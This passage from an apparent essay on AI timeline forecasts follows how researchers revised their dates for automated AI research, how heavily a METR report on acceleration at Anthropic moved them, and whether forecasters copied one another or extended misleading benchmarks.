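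Epoch's index has no such ceiling, but its scale is hard to interpret. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra it rose about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. This steady rise supports Berger's remark that progress was not slowing, but it is weaker evidence that progress has sped up.

In August Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Halstead gave January 2029. They had replaced time horizons as their preferred method with estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. They found it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, programmer speedups and company revenue all gave similar dates. But they fed all three into the same model of AI progress, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate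 models would be.

Kokotajlo disclosed in the August update that he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that the speed-up from AI (counting only the part above normal speed) was doubling every 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 months because the two researchers, whom he respected, thought it was slower. In his simple extrapolation, the speed-up has to grow from 2 times to 20 times, so the part above normal speed goes from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. That gives May 2028 at 5 months per doubling and late November 2027 at 3.6 months. Deferring to them delayed the result by about six months, and mutual averaging has this effect on whoever has the shortest timeline.

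The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts also stayed at about two years from December to August. Their uncertainty remained very different too, with Kokotajlo giving a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030 and Lifland giving the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Although they write forecasts together, this forty-year difference shows that they are not simply copying each other.

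### One report in November

The disagreement narrowed suddenly in November 2026. METR staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

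Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. That is an AI system so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without it. They called METR's report the biggest single source of the change. In August, Lifland had given even odds that the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, would arrive by January 2030, so his timeline shortened by at least two years in under three months.

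They had good reason to be surprised. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. A forecaster should change her mind substantially when something that unlikely happens.

But the estimate depends heavily on the method and on which models are included. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, METR found growth of 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Applying the same 80% to 1.4 gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so a speed-up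 of 1.3 would hardly have surprised him. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4: Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they deserved, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Readers can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. Anyone who adopts the 80% is therefore deferring to METR's reading of documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR is well placed to be trusted on this, since Anthropic didn't pay it beyond giving it free use of its models, and METR's own team had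 not expected much acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues also used several other methods to support their new dates, but these don't add much independent support. For one, they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, so it can't confirm that estimate. Two others extended trends in Anthropic's figures on staff productivity and on automated research. Another came from Davidson, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, yet the funder might later read the group's forecast as an outside opinion.

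Several other people shortened their timelines in the same week. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz thought many of them were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. If he is right, forecasters gave little weight to a claim from a company and then a lot to a similar claim from METR. That could be sensible, because the company has an interest in the answer and METR also used results from unreleased models that outsiders hadn't seen. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

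This episode looks more like a cascade than anything else in the record. Disagreement shrank within days of a respected body's statement, and most people could not examine the evidence behind it. Unlike in a textbook cascade, METR published numbers and a range, so a reader can dispute part of the argument. But a funder who hears five forecasters say in December that AI will automate research in 2027 should ask each of them what they believed on 4 November. If all five changed their forecasts because of METR, she has only one report to weigh, and much of it is redacted.

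### Who moved first?

Dated statements show the order in which people published their views, though not the order in which they formed them.

| Date | Who | Tie to Coefficient Giving | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cotra | Employee | 2050 to 2040 for transformative AI | Lower bar, more confidence in scaling |
| 2022 to October 2023 | Published AI researchers | None for most | 2059 to 2047 for machines better at every task | None asked for; ChatGPT came out in between |
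| 2025 | Redwood Research | Grantee | Lower chance of automated AI research before 2028 | No unusually fast progress |
| 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | None known | Later dates | New model, slower progress than *AI 2027* |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | Metaculus users | Funded platform | Sixteen months later for weakly general AI | None given |
| 12 March 2026 | Berger | Chief executive | Fast progress now his default | New models, METR, Epoch AI, others' accuracy |
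| 2 April 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | None known | About eighteen months earlier | New models, METR |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | None known | Slightly earlier | Programmers' speed-up, revenue |
| Late summer 2026 | Oehlsen | President | Transformative AI may come sooner | Capabilities, revenue, many experts |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | None | 2028 to 2027 for self-improving AI | Test of research judgement, mathematics results |
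| 10 November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | None known | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | METR's report |

In 2022 the funder's analyst changed forecasts before most outsiders did. In 2025 a grantee and the AI Futures Project both pushed their forecasts later. If Coefficient Giving had been closely following its grantees' views, it should have acted with a little less urgency that year. Instead, it set a goal in early 2025 to be able to respond faster if timelines turned out to be short, and by March 2026 Claire Zabel, one of its senior staff, was building a team for that. A funder can prepare for short timelines without expecting them.

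The clearest case of forecasters responding to the same evidence is from spring 2026, when Berger and the AI Futures Project published three weeks apart and both cited Gemini 3, Opus 4.6 and METR's measure. Berger also credited people with short timelines for their accuracy. A month earlier, two of the best known of them had estimated that progress was 65% as fast as they had predicted. Both claims can be right, because Berger was only comparing their accuracy with his own.

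Oehlsen's post is harder to interpret. It came after the forecasters made their spring and August revisions, and they fit its description of "many experts" who now expected transformative AI sooner. This order is consistent with the return link, in which the funder learns from its field that time is short, but it is equally consistent with her reading the news. Outsiders don't help decide between these explanations, since Clark's timeline moved earlier, Metaculus users' moved later, and bond prices gave no clear sign of alarm.

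The people in the table also read one another's drafts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments. The post argued that Anthropic's prediction was unlikely to come true, so the same group can also spread doubt. But publication dates can't show who persuaded whom when everyone has seen the text beforehand. To find out, researchers would need dated private forecasts from before the forecasters talked to one another.

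### Being too slow is not an alibi

Even if the funders' forecasts were mostly too late, and so didn't exaggerate the danger, a cascade could still have produced them. A cascade settles on the right answer more often than not, and did so four times in five in the earlier example. A field could therefore have reached short timelines by copying and still be right about them, but it would lack good grounds for its confidence.

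Copying can also produce dates that are too late, as Cotra's 2020 forecast suggests. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective which found that the model's largest error was underestimating how fast training methods improve. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. Over five years, training becomes 3.7 times more efficient at the first rate and 243 times at the second. Her figure came mainly from one paper, which had measured progress on an image-recognition task that was already easy. Everyone who reran the model without changing that input repeated the error. Cotra had said that she was least sure of this input, and her smaller errors happened to make the forecast later too.

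A good record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't establish that someone can forecast AGI well, either. Two forecasters could both predict next year's test scores perfectly and still have timelines thirty years apart, if one thinks such scores mean that AI will soon do a researcher's job and the other thinks the job consists mostly of things the tests leave out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks, including those from AI. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, too late to inform decisions about 2027.

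### Do the benchmarks overstate progress?

Sceptics argue that almost everyone in this debate has extended a curve that measures the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that such tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI and Google have released data on how their own staff use AI, which show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's curve would predict.

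Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had found a similar gap earlier in 2026, but drew a different conclusion. It reported that the time horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies was a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks, while the horizon on software tasks that are easy to check was about 20 times longer. If METR's tasks gave a horizon of 16 hours, the same model would manage five to eight hours on ordinary company work and about eight working weeks on easy-to-check work, so no single number describes what it can do.

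The size of the gap matters much less than whether it is growing. If AI's time horizon on real work is always a third of its horizon on METR's tasks, and both double every four months, a forecaster who ignored the gap would be off by only about six months. If the gap keeps widening, the horizon on real work is growing more slowly, and the forecast could be off by years. Redwood Research did not think the gap was growing rapidly. Naam, with later data, thinks it widens every month.

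People's reports of their own productivity don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet in METR's controlled trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The tools have improved a great deal since, and Anthropic's staff use better ones than the public can buy, but a company that had become 12 times as productive would probably be improving its models more than twice as fast.

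Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. So the strongest evidence that AI research has sped up comes from a company that keeps most of its data private, while the strongest evidence of a shortfall comes from companies that have published more. Both findings could be true of the companies they describe. If Naam is right about the industry as a whole, the forecasts of everyone who extended METR's curve will be too early by a similar amount, whether or not they looked at one another's dates.
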